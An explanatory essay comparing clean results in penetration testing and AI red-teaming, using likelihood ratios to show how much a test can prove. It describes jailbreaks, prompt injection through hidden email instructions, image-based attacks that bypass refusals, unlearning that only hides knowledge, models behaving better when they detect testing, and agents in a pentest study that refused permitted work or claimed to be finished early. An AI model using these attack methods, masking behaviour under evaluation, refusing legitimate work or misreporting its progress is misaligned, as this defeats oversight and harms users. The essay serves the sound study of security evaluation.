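# What a clean result shows in penetration testing and in AI red-teaming

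## When finding nothing counts as evidence

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a software system within an agreed scope and time. AI red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make an AI model, or a product built on one, behave harmfully or insecurely. Organisations use both to find faults before a real attacker does. Both sometimes end in a clean result, which is a test report in which the testers did not find the kind of failure they were looking for. A clean result can be strong evidence that the system is safe, or almost none, depending mostly on how likely the testers were to find the failure if it existed.

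### The two kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a common procedure for penetration testing in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. Testers first agree on rules and goals with the system's owner. They then gather information about the target and compare it with databases of known vulnerabilities. Next they try to exploit each suspected weakness. A success confirms that the weakness is real and often gives them a foothold for further searching. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. Finally, the testers give the owner a report describing the vulnerabilities, rating the risks and advising on repairs.

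The owner of a system usually commissions its penetration test. The British government requires such tests for its digital services, and its guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells teams to bring in an outside firm before a service opens to the public in trial form or handles real users' data. *CHECK penetration testing* describes the scheme under which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves firms for this work. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) asks customers to give the testers network plans and a realistic amount of time, and urges them to treat the test as a way to improve security rather than a "tick-box exercise". The report goes to the people who run the service, with a plain summary for managers and enough detail for engineers to plan repairs. Although the report is meant as a list of repairs, a customer who gets an empty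 one may be tempted to use it as a certificate that the system is secure.

The definition of AI red-teaming is less settled. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, frequently under controlled conditions and with the help of the system's developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reserves the term for evaluation by third parties. That would exclude Microsoft's own AI Red Team. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how that team emulates real-world attacks on models and whole products, and also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The team identifies risks but leaves the remedies to the product teams.

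According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), developers of the most advanced models use both in-house and external red-teamers before release and publish summaries of the findings in documents called system cards. A clean result in a system card therefore reaches customers, journalists and regulators, few of whom can question the testers. British guidance, by contrast, treats a penetration-test report as sensitive and restricts it to people who need to understand the risks.

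Those readers also need to know what the exercise involved. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found wide variation. Some instructions only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others named one area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. The instructions for two exercises aimed at the same system and the same class of harm could have almost nothing in common. The term "red-teaming" now also covers automated attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that these attacks blur the line between red-teaming and benchmarking, which is scoring a model on a standard set of test items. Readers therefore learn very little from "red-teamed, no failures found" unless they also know who tried what, and for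 how long.

### What an AI red team attacks

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of a vast number of internal connections until the outputs fit the training examples and goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with software that follows hand-written instructions. An engineer cannot look up how the model will answer a particular request, because no line of code determines the answer.

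Chance also affects the result, because a model usually generates its answer piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random. The same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 2 model 328 prompts and sampled five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, and one of the four disrupted the model only about half the time. A tester who tried that prompt once could easily have recorded a pass.

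Safeguards are any measures developers use that are meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. For example, developers can train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, or add separate filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". It matters more than an isolated success because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for every request.

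In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link because it cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Unlike in a typical jailbreak, the person typing is the victim rather than the attacker, and a red team that attacked only through the chat box would miss the problem.

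### The rule for evidence of absence

The philosopher Christopher Stephens argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (2011) that the familiar motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is usually false. Someone in a snowbound cabin who looks outside and sees no bear tracks has some evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, invoked the motto in 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

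Stephens also describes two cases where the inference fails. Someone who never looks outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none isn't evidence that no bear came. Nor is it evidence for someone who looks but shares the cabin with a friend who habitually covers up bear tracks, because clean snow is then equally likely either way. Both cases have counterparts in security work. Testers may never try the relevant kind of attack, or a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

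A clean result supports safety only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the flaw were present. The mere possibility that an enemy is hiding never makes a clean result evidence of danger. The essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* criticizes the American politician Earl Warren for treating a lack of sabotage as confirmation that a Fifth Column, a hidden group of saboteurs, existed. Such a group might well delay its attack, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs.

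Stephens adds that this reasoning shows which way belief should move, but not how far. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which for a clean result is the probability of that result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds of a flaw before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence of safety.

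Suppose a buyer starts from even odds that a program contains a certain flaw, and the testers never report a flaw that isn't there. If they find the flaw 90% of the time when it is present, a clean result is 0.1 times as likely with the flaw as without it. The odds fall to 0.1 to 1, so the chance that the flaw is there drops from 50% to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If they find it only 10% of the time, a clean result is 0.9 times as likely with the flaw as without it, and the chance drops only to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. Both teams would write the same sentence in their reports, but the second team's report gives the buyer almost no evidence that the flaw is absent.

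The assumption of no false alarms suits a penetration test fairly well, since the testers confirm a weakness by exploiting it. It suits AI red-teaming less well, because a "safe" model there generally means one whose risk is acceptable, and a skilled attacker may still occasionally get something harmful out of it. Kaur therefore uses two rates: how often a testing procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and how often it does so from an acceptable one. For a single run of the procedure, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is one minus the first rate, divided by one minus the second. Every row of the table starts from even odds. The first two rows are the example above, and the other three use rates that Kaur chose for illustration.

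| Harm found if unsafe | Harm found if safe | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of "unsafe" after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.90 | 47% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 50% |

In the bottom row, the team breaks nine in ten unsafe models but also nine in ten safe ones, so its failure to break a model carries no information about whether that model is safe. The value of a clean result depends on the gap between these two rates, not on a high success rate alone. Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report even the rate for unsafe models, which they could measure on a model known to be unsafe.

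The starting odds matter just as much, and even odds may be too optimistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that human experts and attack algorithms consistently extract harmful behaviour from the most advanced AI systems. Someone who took that record to mean a 90% chance that a new model has an exploitable failure would still put the chance at 47% after a clean result from the better team in the first example, which catches nine flaws in ten. Someone who started at 10% would end at 9% after a clean result from the worse team. The better team's clean result also led to 9%, but from even odds, whereas here nearly all the confidence was there before the testing began, so how safe a system seems after a test doesn't show how much the test contributed.

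Security specialists reached a similar view without the arithmetic. In an excerpt from *Software Security*, published on a Princeton University blog, Gary McGraw called automated application-testing tools "badness-ometers". Their scale runs from "deep trouble" to "who knows" and never reaches "secure", because simple, ready-made tests miss most vulnerabilities. A pass is still slight evidence of a good program if the tools would have caught even a few bad ones, so "who knows" is a little too strong if taken literally, but it seems right as a description of a likelihood ratio close to 1. McGraw was writing about ready-made tests, however, and a skilled team that examines a program in detail may have a much better ratio.

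### Four claims that a clean result may support

So far, "the flaw" has meant one specific thing. In practice, people cite clean results for claims that range from narrow to broad, and a test that is good evidence for a narrow claim can be almost no evidence for a broad one.

The narrowest claim is that *this attack failed*. This claim is true if the testers kept proper records and judged the outcome correctly. But it covers less for a language model than for most conventional software, because the randomness described above means an attack that failed once may succeed when repeated word for word.

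A broader claim is that *attacks of this class fail*. For a website, the class might be SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data. For a model, it might be harmful requests disguised as role-play. Testers try some members of the class and infer that the rest would also fail, which is reasonable if they all depend on the same underlying cause. Penetration testers often make such claims. The Cyber Resilience Centre for the South West, in *What is a penetration test?* (2023), says that a well-scoped test can give confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known vulnerabilities at the time. The inference is riskier with models. Kaur warns that a model which refuses one formulation may have learned only a surface pattern, and cites published attacks that succeed by changing the tense or language of a request.

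Developers and regulators often care most about a third claim, that *failures are rare in use*. The number of trials limits how low a failure rate testers can establish, and the trials must resemble the use in question. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Without an argument linking the two, a perfect score on the prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate among real users. Kaur notes that the test prompts could be close to real attack traffic, as their designers intended, but no large public collection of such traffic exists to check against.

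The broadest claim, that *no attacker can succeed*, does not follow from failures being rare. An input that ordinary users would almost never type by accident adds next to nothing to the failure rate, yet an attacker who knows it can type it every time. A clean result barely supports the claim, though one reproducible success is enough to refute it. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at about 1 when the question is whether any method could draw out a rare harmful output, because ordinary test prompts would probably miss it whether or not the model could produce it.

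Attackers also work under fewer restrictions than testers. NIST notes that an organisation's policies may bar testers from using particular tools or confine them to certain hours, and that a test may stop before a step that would cause damage. Similarly, Feffer and colleagues note that the written instructions for an AI red-teaming exercise implicitly limit the harms it can reveal. NIST lists a more modest use for penetration tests, which is to estimate how sophisticated an attacker would have to be to get in. A capable team's failure to get in is evidence about that, provided that the report states what the team was allowed to try.

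## How a penetration test searches for known kinds of flaw

Penetration testers know many of the ways earlier systems failed, and they usually check whether a new system fails in the same ways. This raises their chance of finding a flaw that exists, so a clean result is stronger evidence that the system is secure. It also limits the search mostly to kinds of flaw that somebody has seen before.

### The Flaw Hypothesis Methodology

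Weissman developed the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, a systematic way to search for flaws, in the early 1970s and describes it in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995). The method treats each suspected flaw as a hypothesis and has four stages.

In the first stage, flaw generation, the testers study the system's design documents, code and manuals, then brainstorm ways to attack it. Weissman lists ten productive sources of ideas, beginning with flaws found in similar systems. Others include unclear parts of the design, assumptions about the system's initial state, and interfaces between components, which often nobody is responsible for designing. The team writes up each suspected flaw on its own sheet.

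The second stage is flaw confirmation. The team ranks the sheets by how probable each flaw is and how much damage it would do, and usually studies only those ranked high or medium. Testers do most of the checking at their desks, reading the code to work out whether each flaw exists. Weissman estimates that one person gets through ten to twenty sheets a month. The team uses live tests for flaws that are complex or depend on timing, and runs them on a separate copy of the system because a successful test may crash it.

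In the third stage, flaw generalization, the team asks why each confirmed flaw exists and where else the same cause may have produced flaws. Testers of one IBM operating system traced a simple coding error to shared library code, and so found the same mistake in many other places. The team also looks for minor flaws that become serious in combination. In the last stage, flaw elimination, the testers recommend repairs, or outside precautions where a repair is impractical. They have to test again after the repairs, since a repair can introduce a new flaw.

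Weissman says that four people testing a weakly protected system for six months typically write about 1,000 hypotheses, assess the 400 most important and confirm 50 to 100 of them. That leaves about 600 that nobody has assessed. If one in fifty of those were true, the system would have twelve more flaws that the team had thought of but never looked into. Weissman lists several possible stopping points, such as a set number of flaws or a set amount of time, but says that most tests end when the money and resources run out.

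The guideline was for computers that had to meet the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria. These criteria, first published in 1983, rated systems from C1 (minimal trust) through C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (high trust). To earn a B2, B3 or A1 rating, a system had to complete penetration testing without the testers finding a flaw. The criteria did not require penetration testing for C1, C2 or B1. Designers built those systems for protected surroundings, and Weissman thought that a hostile test would always be likely to find a flaw in them.

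Weissman wrote that penetration testing "can not prove or even demonstrate that a system is flawless", and that even the highest-rated systems had flaws, though far fewer. Certification required a clean result, but it also relied on other evidence, including design documents, analyses of the code and, for A1, mathematical proofs about the design.

### Lists of weakness classes

Weissman's testers had to collect past experience from scattered publications, some of them secret. Today much of it is in public lists. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, numbers and describes several hundred weakness classes, which are kinds of software flaw with a known cause. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer organisation, publishes a testing guide for websites that explains how to check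 for each class in turn.

A tester can turn an entry in a list of known kinds of flaw into a test with a definite expected result. For example, if a standard requires a site to reject very common passwords, the tester tries to open an account with one and records whether the site refuses. Two testers who work from the same list will make many of the same checks, and their reports can state which ones they made. Someone reading a clean report then knows at least which kinds of flaw the testers looked for.

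These lists change with experience. OWASP also ranks the most serious risks to websites in its Top 10. Broken access control, which lets people reach pages or data that should be closed to them, was tenth around 2010 and first in the 2021 edition. A tester who spent most of their time on the top of the older list would have spent little on a class of flaw that later proved more important.

### An example with forty input points

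An imaginary online shop takes in data at 40 points, such as the search box, the login form and the address fields. The owner wants to know whether the shop is vulnerable to SQL injection.

The cause of SQL injection is well understood. A vulnerable program builds a command in SQL, a language many databases use, by joining its own text to whatever the user typed, so the database may treat part of the user's text as a command.

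Testers first need a list of the input points, which automated tools called scanners compile by following every link and noting every form. *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (Doupé, Cova and Vigna, 2010) divides a scanner into three parts. A crawler finds the pages and their inputs, an attack module sends each input values that might trigger a flaw, and an analysis module examines the replies. A database error in the reply is a strong hint of SQL injection. Some scanners also try to make the database pause, then check whether the reply comes late.

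All three parts have to work, so the chance of finding a flaw is the product of the chances of reaching it, triggering it and recognising the result. Suppose that one of the shop's 40 points is vulnerable, that it is equally likely to be any of them, and that testers who reach it have a 90% chance of spotting the flaw. If they reach all 40 points, their chance of finding it is 90%. If ten points are behind a login they don't have, the chance falls to 30/40 × 90%, or 67.5%. If the owner initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw, a clean result lowers that to 9% in the first case and about 25% in the second. The second figure is probably too low, because points that testers can't easily reach have usually been tested less in the past as well.

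Testers who have the source code can do better, because they can search it for every place where the program sends a command to the database and read how it builds each one. This also catches an indirect form of the flaw, in which the program stores a customer's name safely but later uses it unsafely in a command on a different page.

Reading the code can also settle whether a repair works. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a fixed command with gaps in it, and sends the user's data separately to fill the gaps. The database never interprets the data as part of the command, whatever the user types. A tester who sees that a program handles an input this way doesn't need to try thousands of strings there, because the repair covers all of them. (It doesn't cover everything in a command. A program that lets users choose the name of a column, for instance, has to check the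 choice against a fixed list.)

If the testers had the code, checked every database command and found them all properly built, a clean report is strong evidence that this version of the shop has no SQL injection vulnerability. The evidence is strong because SQL injection has a known cause, the testers can list the places where it could occur, and there is a repair that works for every input. Language models have no classes of weakness with these three properties. The shop's clean report gives no evidence about weaknesses the testers did not look for.

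### How often tests find what is there

Doupé and colleagues built a working photo-sharing site, planted sixteen flaws in it, and ran eleven commercial and free scanners against it with three levels of human help. Even with the most help, no scanner found more than six flaws, and all eleven missed the same eight. A group of students with average security skills found every flaw but one.

The results for individual flaws show where the scanners failed.

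| Planted flaw | Scanners that found it, of 11 | What made it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the login form | 11 | The form is public and the reply gives the flaw away |
| SQL injection through a stored name | 0 | The scanner must first create an account |
| Injection of operating-system commands | 1 | The page doesn't display the result, but one scanner noticed a slow reply |
| Easily guessed administrator password | 0 | One scanner logged in with it and did not report a problem |
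| Discount coupon that works repeatedly | 0 | The scanner must know what a coupon is for |

The first two rows belong to the same weakness class on the same site, yet every scanner found one flaw and none found the other. Five of the eleven needed extra set-up to find even the easy one. "We scanned for SQL injection and found none" could therefore be strong evidence about a login form but no evidence about a stored name. The scanners in this test are long out of date, so the numbers don't describe today's tools. The reasons for the failures are more lasting, especially for the coupon, because a scanner can't learn from a general list how often a particular shop means to let its customers use a discount.

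Human testers miss a lot too when the target is large. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten professionals to attack a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each tester had an ordinary student account and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The university already ran monthly vulnerability scans and had strict rules for installing updates. Together the ten found 49 distinct, valid vulnerabilities, but each found only between 3 and 13. Most of them found the same two flaws, and most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

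All ten testers found at least one critical vulnerability, meaning one that gives an attacker control of a system or administrator's rights. A clean report from a similar tester on a similar network would therefore be good evidence that the network was in much better condition. It would be only weak evidence that a particular flaw was absent. A flaw that one or two testers in ten discover has a 10% to 20% chance of being found in a single test. Someone who started from even odds that the flaw was there would still put the chance at 44% to 47% after one tester failed to report it. The true detection rate is probably even lower, since the 49 flaws don't include any that all ten testers missed.

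A client who hired the most productive of these testers and fixed everything in the report would still have had at least 36 of the 49 vulnerabilities. More time or a smaller target would presumably have helped. Weissman also mentions using several independent teams and gaining confidence if they all find little. The small overlap between the ten professionals' findings suggests that a second team can find many flaws the first missed.

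Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same networks. These are programs that use a language model to carry out a long task. Their own system, ARTEMIS, directs a changing group of agents. In its better configuration, it submitted eleven findings, nine of them valid, and came second in a ranking that included the ten people. In the other configuration, only 55% of its findings were valid, so it is less safe to assume that a tester never reports a flaw that isn't there when the tester is an agent.

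Three of the other agents reported no vulnerabilities. Two had refused the task, and the third had got stuck while mapping the network. They would have reported the same thing on a secure network, so the likelihood ratio of their results is 1. OpenAI's Codex found some flaws, but it reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes. Anyone who receives a clean result from an automated tester needs a log of what it did.

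### Scope, time and skill

A known class of flaw can survive even a very large search. In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in libwebp, a Google image library that the Chrome and Safari browsers use. The library reserved a fixed amount of memory and could write past the end of it. This is one of the oldest classes of software weakness, and Weissman had already called a version of it pervasive. Google had tested the library by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* reports that Google's large fuzzing programme, OSS-Fuzz, had not caught the flaw, although fuzzers usually find errors of this kind if they have enough time and can reach the relevant code.

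Commercial testers have much less time. SANS's *What's the point of application pen testing* argues that outside testers with only a few weeks may not learn how a large application works, and are bound to miss important parts of it. *Misinterpreted*, an article by the testing firm Include Security about how clients misread its reports, gives other unwelcome reasons for a clean report. The agreed scope may have been narrow, some features may not have worked in the test environment, or the testers may have had no accounts for certain types of user. The testers may also have lacked the source code or been bad at the job. The firm accepts that a clean report is sometimes good news, particularly for a program that has been tested repeatedly and has changed little since.

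The client often controls these limits. Michel (2017), a professional penetration tester, points out in *The Validity of Penetration Tests* that organisations which need a security certificate to enter a market usually choose and pay their own auditors, and have a reason to keep the scope small. In an extreme case Michel describes, a client offered two internet addresses as a measure of the security of an entire cloud system, although a clean result would be evidence only about those two addresses.

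Michel suggests asking what the client excluded and why, how many hours the testers spent testing, and how skilled they were. The answers help a reader estimate how likely the testers were to find a flaw, which few reports state directly. Include Security adds that a strong report explains how the system works and why certain classes of vulnerability were absent. The owner of the imaginary shop would learn much more from "all database commands use parameterised queries" than from "we found no SQL injection".

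### Can a penetration test show that software is secure?

Security specialists have argued for decades about how much a clean result is worth. Gary McGraw, on one side of that argument, calls ready-made security tests "badness-ometers". In *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, published in Dr. Dobb's, McGraw accepts that penetration testing works well for networks, because people know how a network should be set up. Testers can check whether a firewall blocks the right connections and whether standard programs are up to date. Custom software has no such standard configuration. McGraw also asks whether knowing two of the five ways into a system is good or bad when the client can't tell that there are five.

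Daniel Geer and John Harthorne, of the security firm @stake, argue more generally in *Penetration Testing* that a test can prove a system insecure by breaking into it, but that proving it secure would require a complete list of possible insecurities to rule out. Geer holds that nobody can know the full list while technology keeps advancing, and concludes that "no penetration tester can prove security", just as no doctor can prove that a patient has no hidden disease.

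This objection holds against the claim that a system has no flaws of any kind. It is weaker against narrower claims, because some lists can be complete, such as the list of database commands in the imaginary shop. A clean result can also be evidence without being proof, just as a negative medical test makes a particular disease less likely.

McGraw's article prompted a reply on Secure Coding, a mailing list for software security specialists. In that reply, *ddj*, Nash (2006) agreed that testers can never try every possible attack. But Nash argued that skilled testers follow the methods attackers use, so their coverage of the relevant attacks is "actually quite good". For many businesses that is enough. Nash preferred modest claims, such as that an application resists known automatic attacks, or that a software update has not changed how it performs in security tests. Nash also quoted a friend's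 point that only a test of the installed system reveals everything an attacker could reach, since a new application may have a few thousand lines of original code on top of millions written by others.

McGraw (2006), in *ddj*, replied the same day, agreeing with most of this but insisting that a test can't show how good security is, "only how bad it is". McGraw also warned against treating the findings as a checklist that will make a system secure once completed.

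Neither of them gave detection rates. The figures from Lin and colleagues support McGraw's warning, because fixing everything on any one tester's list would have left many known vulnerabilities. But they count against the stronger claim that tests reveal only badness. All ten testers found something critical on a badly flawed network, so a clean result from one of them would have been some evidence in the network's favor. Nash's point about relevant attacks is harder to judge, because the study counted the flaws testers found, not the ones real attackers would have used.

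Nash's modest claims have also become harder to support. In 2006, "known, automatic attacks" meant simple scanning tools. Lin and colleagues report that attackers have begun to use AI. They put the cost of one version of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. A tester who says today that an application resists automatic attacks needs to have tried AI agents as well.

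## Why a language model's inputs cannot be divided up in the same way

The testers of the imaginary shop could rule out SQL injection because they could see from the code that a parameterised query handles all text in the same way. People who test a language model have no such code to read. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain this difference, though it is often given as the reason, because almost every program also has too many inputs to test.

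### The number of inputs is not the difference

A program that adds two 64-bit numbers (whole numbers written with 64 binary digits) has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Testers can't try every input in either case, so it hardly matters to them that the language model has vastly more.

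Testers can still check the adding program thoroughly. Suppose it adds the way people do on paper, one column at a time from the right, carrying a 1 when needed. In binary, each column has two digits and a carry, each 0 or 1, so there are eight cases. If the same few lines of code handle all 64 columns, a tester can cover all 2¹²⁸ inputs by trying the eight cases and reading the code to confirm that it moves from column to column correctly and passes on the carry.

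In a simple form of partition testing, testers divide the possible inputs into classes whose members the program should handle alike, then try one or two of each. For example, a shop might charge £4 for delivery on orders under £50, deliver larger orders free and reject negative amounts. A tester might try -£1, £20 and £80, and also £49.99 and £50, since programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. The £20 test also covers £21 because the code handles both amounts in the same way. If a programmer had added a special rule for orders of exactly £37.12, a tester without the code would probably miss it, but one who read the code would see the rule and add another class.

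A language model also runs on code, but that code is fairly short and does much the same arithmetic for every prompt. Whether the model refuses a request depends on billions of connection strengths acting together, and nobody knows how to use them to sort prompts into groups that the model handles alike. A test of one prompt is therefore evidence about other prompts only if the tester has some other reason to think the model handles them alike.

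### Requests with the same meaning

The obvious reason to group two prompts together would be that they mean the same thing. If a model refuses a request in English, a tester might expect it to refuse the same request in Welsh. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) define this expectation formally in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. They pair up inputs that have the same meaning and are equally harmful, such as English requests and their Welsh translations, and call the set of pairs a linking, M. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to either member of a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. If a model were M-link safe for these translations, testers would need to try only the English requests.

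Broomfield and colleagues then gave models the same requests in different forms. They sent one collection of 4,136 harmful instructions either in a single message or split across several. They presented a second collection of 500 harmful instructions as typed text, as a picture of the text, or as several pictures that each showed part of it. A language model judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rate for English instructions in the second collection, without code or added colours.

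| Model | Typed text | One picture | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 26% |

A tester who used only typed text would have thought Gemini 1.5 Flash quite safe, yet the same requests worked 72% of the time as pictures. The most dangerous form was typed text for GPT-4o mini, one picture for Gemini 1.5 Flash and several pictures for the other four models, so a cautious tester could not rely on one form for all of them. GPT-4o mini had low scores for pictures, but 46% of attacks on it succeeded when the researchers disguised words with a colour code and spread the request over several pictures.

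Two ways of sending an attack can also have similar average success rates but differ greatly on individual requests. Across all the models, text attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% over several. On Claude 3 Opus, however, 8.3% of the successful attacks worked only in a single message. Another 41.7% worked only over several messages, and a tester who never split up a request would have missed them.

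Some of the variation reflects how well the models could read. They properly understood fewer than 3% of the Welsh and Tamil instructions shown as pictures, and a model that can't read a request is unlikely to carry it out. A clean result for such pictures may therefore be a poor guide to how a later model that reads Welsh better will behave.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *StructBreak* (2026) reported that harmful requests in a structured visual form succeeded in at least 15 of 20 cases on each of six models, including GPT-5. This figure alone doesn't show that those models would have refused the same requests in plain text.

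Broomfield and colleagues also tried to create the missing classes artificially. Their defence has a model first rewrite the whole input, including any pictures, as a plain English instruction. If the model refuses the rewritten version, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. This cut the success rate of the two kinds of attack that had worked best on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while the false-alarm rate on harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%. If the rewriting always preserved the meaning, testers could concentrate on plain English and apply the results to every other form. But the rewriter is a language model, and if it drops the harmful part of a request, the rewritten version passes and the model answers the harmful original.

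Even a perfect rewriter would deal only with requests that mean the same thing. It would not help a tester predict how a model will respond to a different request, or to an attacker who invents a story to justify the original one. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistently a model responds to different versions of a request, and how much better new families of attack work than familiar ones. Those two figures would give readers some idea of how well the tested prompts represent others.

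### Varying answers and unclear failures

Even if prompts could be divided into good classes, one test could not stand for a whole class, because it may not show whether even the tested prompt can get a harmful answer. If a prompt gets a harmful answer one time in five, a tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After five runs, that chance is still 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Most ordinary programs give the same output when a tester repeats an input under the same conditions, though some vary, especially where timing matters. Developers can remove most of a model's randomness by making it always choose the most likely next token, but then they are testing a setting that many users won't have.

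The variation also makes it less clear what a failure rate measures. In the Claude 2 test described earlier, Anthropic collected 1,640 responses to 328 prompts but reported the number of prompts that produced a harmful response. Kaur points out that readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from this number, although responses are what users receive.

Testers also need to recognise a failure. An adding program has one right answer for each input, and a second program can check it. SQL injection is almost as clear, since the database either ran the attacker's command or did not. Nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful output. A general explanation of how a poison works might suit a textbook, but a few added practical details might make it useful to a murderer, and reasonable judges will disagree about how much detail makes it harmful.

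Broomfield and colleagues used an automated judge to score each answer from 0 to 1 and counted any score above 0 as a success. A higher threshold could have produced lower success rates from the same answers. When they checked the harmless requests that their rewriting defence seemed to have flagged wrongly, they found that the judge had caused most of the apparent errors. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, and that a stricter judge will find a higher rate. A test that finds no failures may therefore show only that the judge was lenient.

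### Repairs that leave the cause in place

A programmer who replaces an unsafe database command with a parameterised query removes the cause of the flaw. When red-teamers find a jailbreak, developers often train the model to refuse similar prompts. This makes a harmful answer less likely for those prompts and any others the model handles similarly. But nobody can point to the part of the model that caused the failure and show that it is gone.

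"Unlearning" is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous material about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A tester who only asked questions might not see the difference, because a model can give a wrong answer whether the knowledge is hidden or missing. The difference would show only if somebody found an input that brought the hidden knowledge back.

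In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's NCSC published in December 2025, David C warns that many web security specialists wrongly assume the two attacks are alike. They do look similar, since in both cases text that should only be data acts as an instruction.

A database engine handles commands and data differently, which is why a parameterised query can keep them apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions and any outside text, such as an email, as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can label the outside text as data, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or try to detect injected instructions. David C accepts that these measures reduce the risk, but none of them creates a boundary that the model always enforces. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely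 as SQL injection can be.

If that is right, a clean result from a prompt injection test is weak evidence about wordings the testers did not try. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. The post recommends using ordinary code to limit what the model can do. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should not have access to any tool the developer wouldn't let those strangers use directly.

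Limits of this kind let testers make some broad claims after all. If testers confirm from the code that an email assistant has no access to payments while it reads outside mail, then no wording of an email can make it send money. This claim covers every input because it depends on the conventional software around the model. The testers still can't rule out that some email will make the assistant write a false summary.

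### A theorem about rare behaviour

There is also a mathematical argument that making a failure rarer is not enough. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves, within a simplified framework, that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the length of the prompt.

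The framework treats the model as a mixture of two imaginary models, one that shows the bad behaviour and one that does not. The bad one starts with some small weight, α, and the good one with the rest. The text of a prompt then changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds of a flaw. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by a ratio, which is how likely the bad component was to produce that sentence divided by how likely the good one was. If the ratio is *r* for every sentence, then after *n* sentences:

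odds of the bad component = α/(1 − α) × *r*ⁿ

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence is ten times as likely to come from the bad component. The odds are about even after six sentences and about 100 to 1 in favour of the bad component after eight. If further training cut α to one in a billion, the behaviour would be a thousand times rarer without a prompt, but an attacker would need only three more sentences to trigger it.

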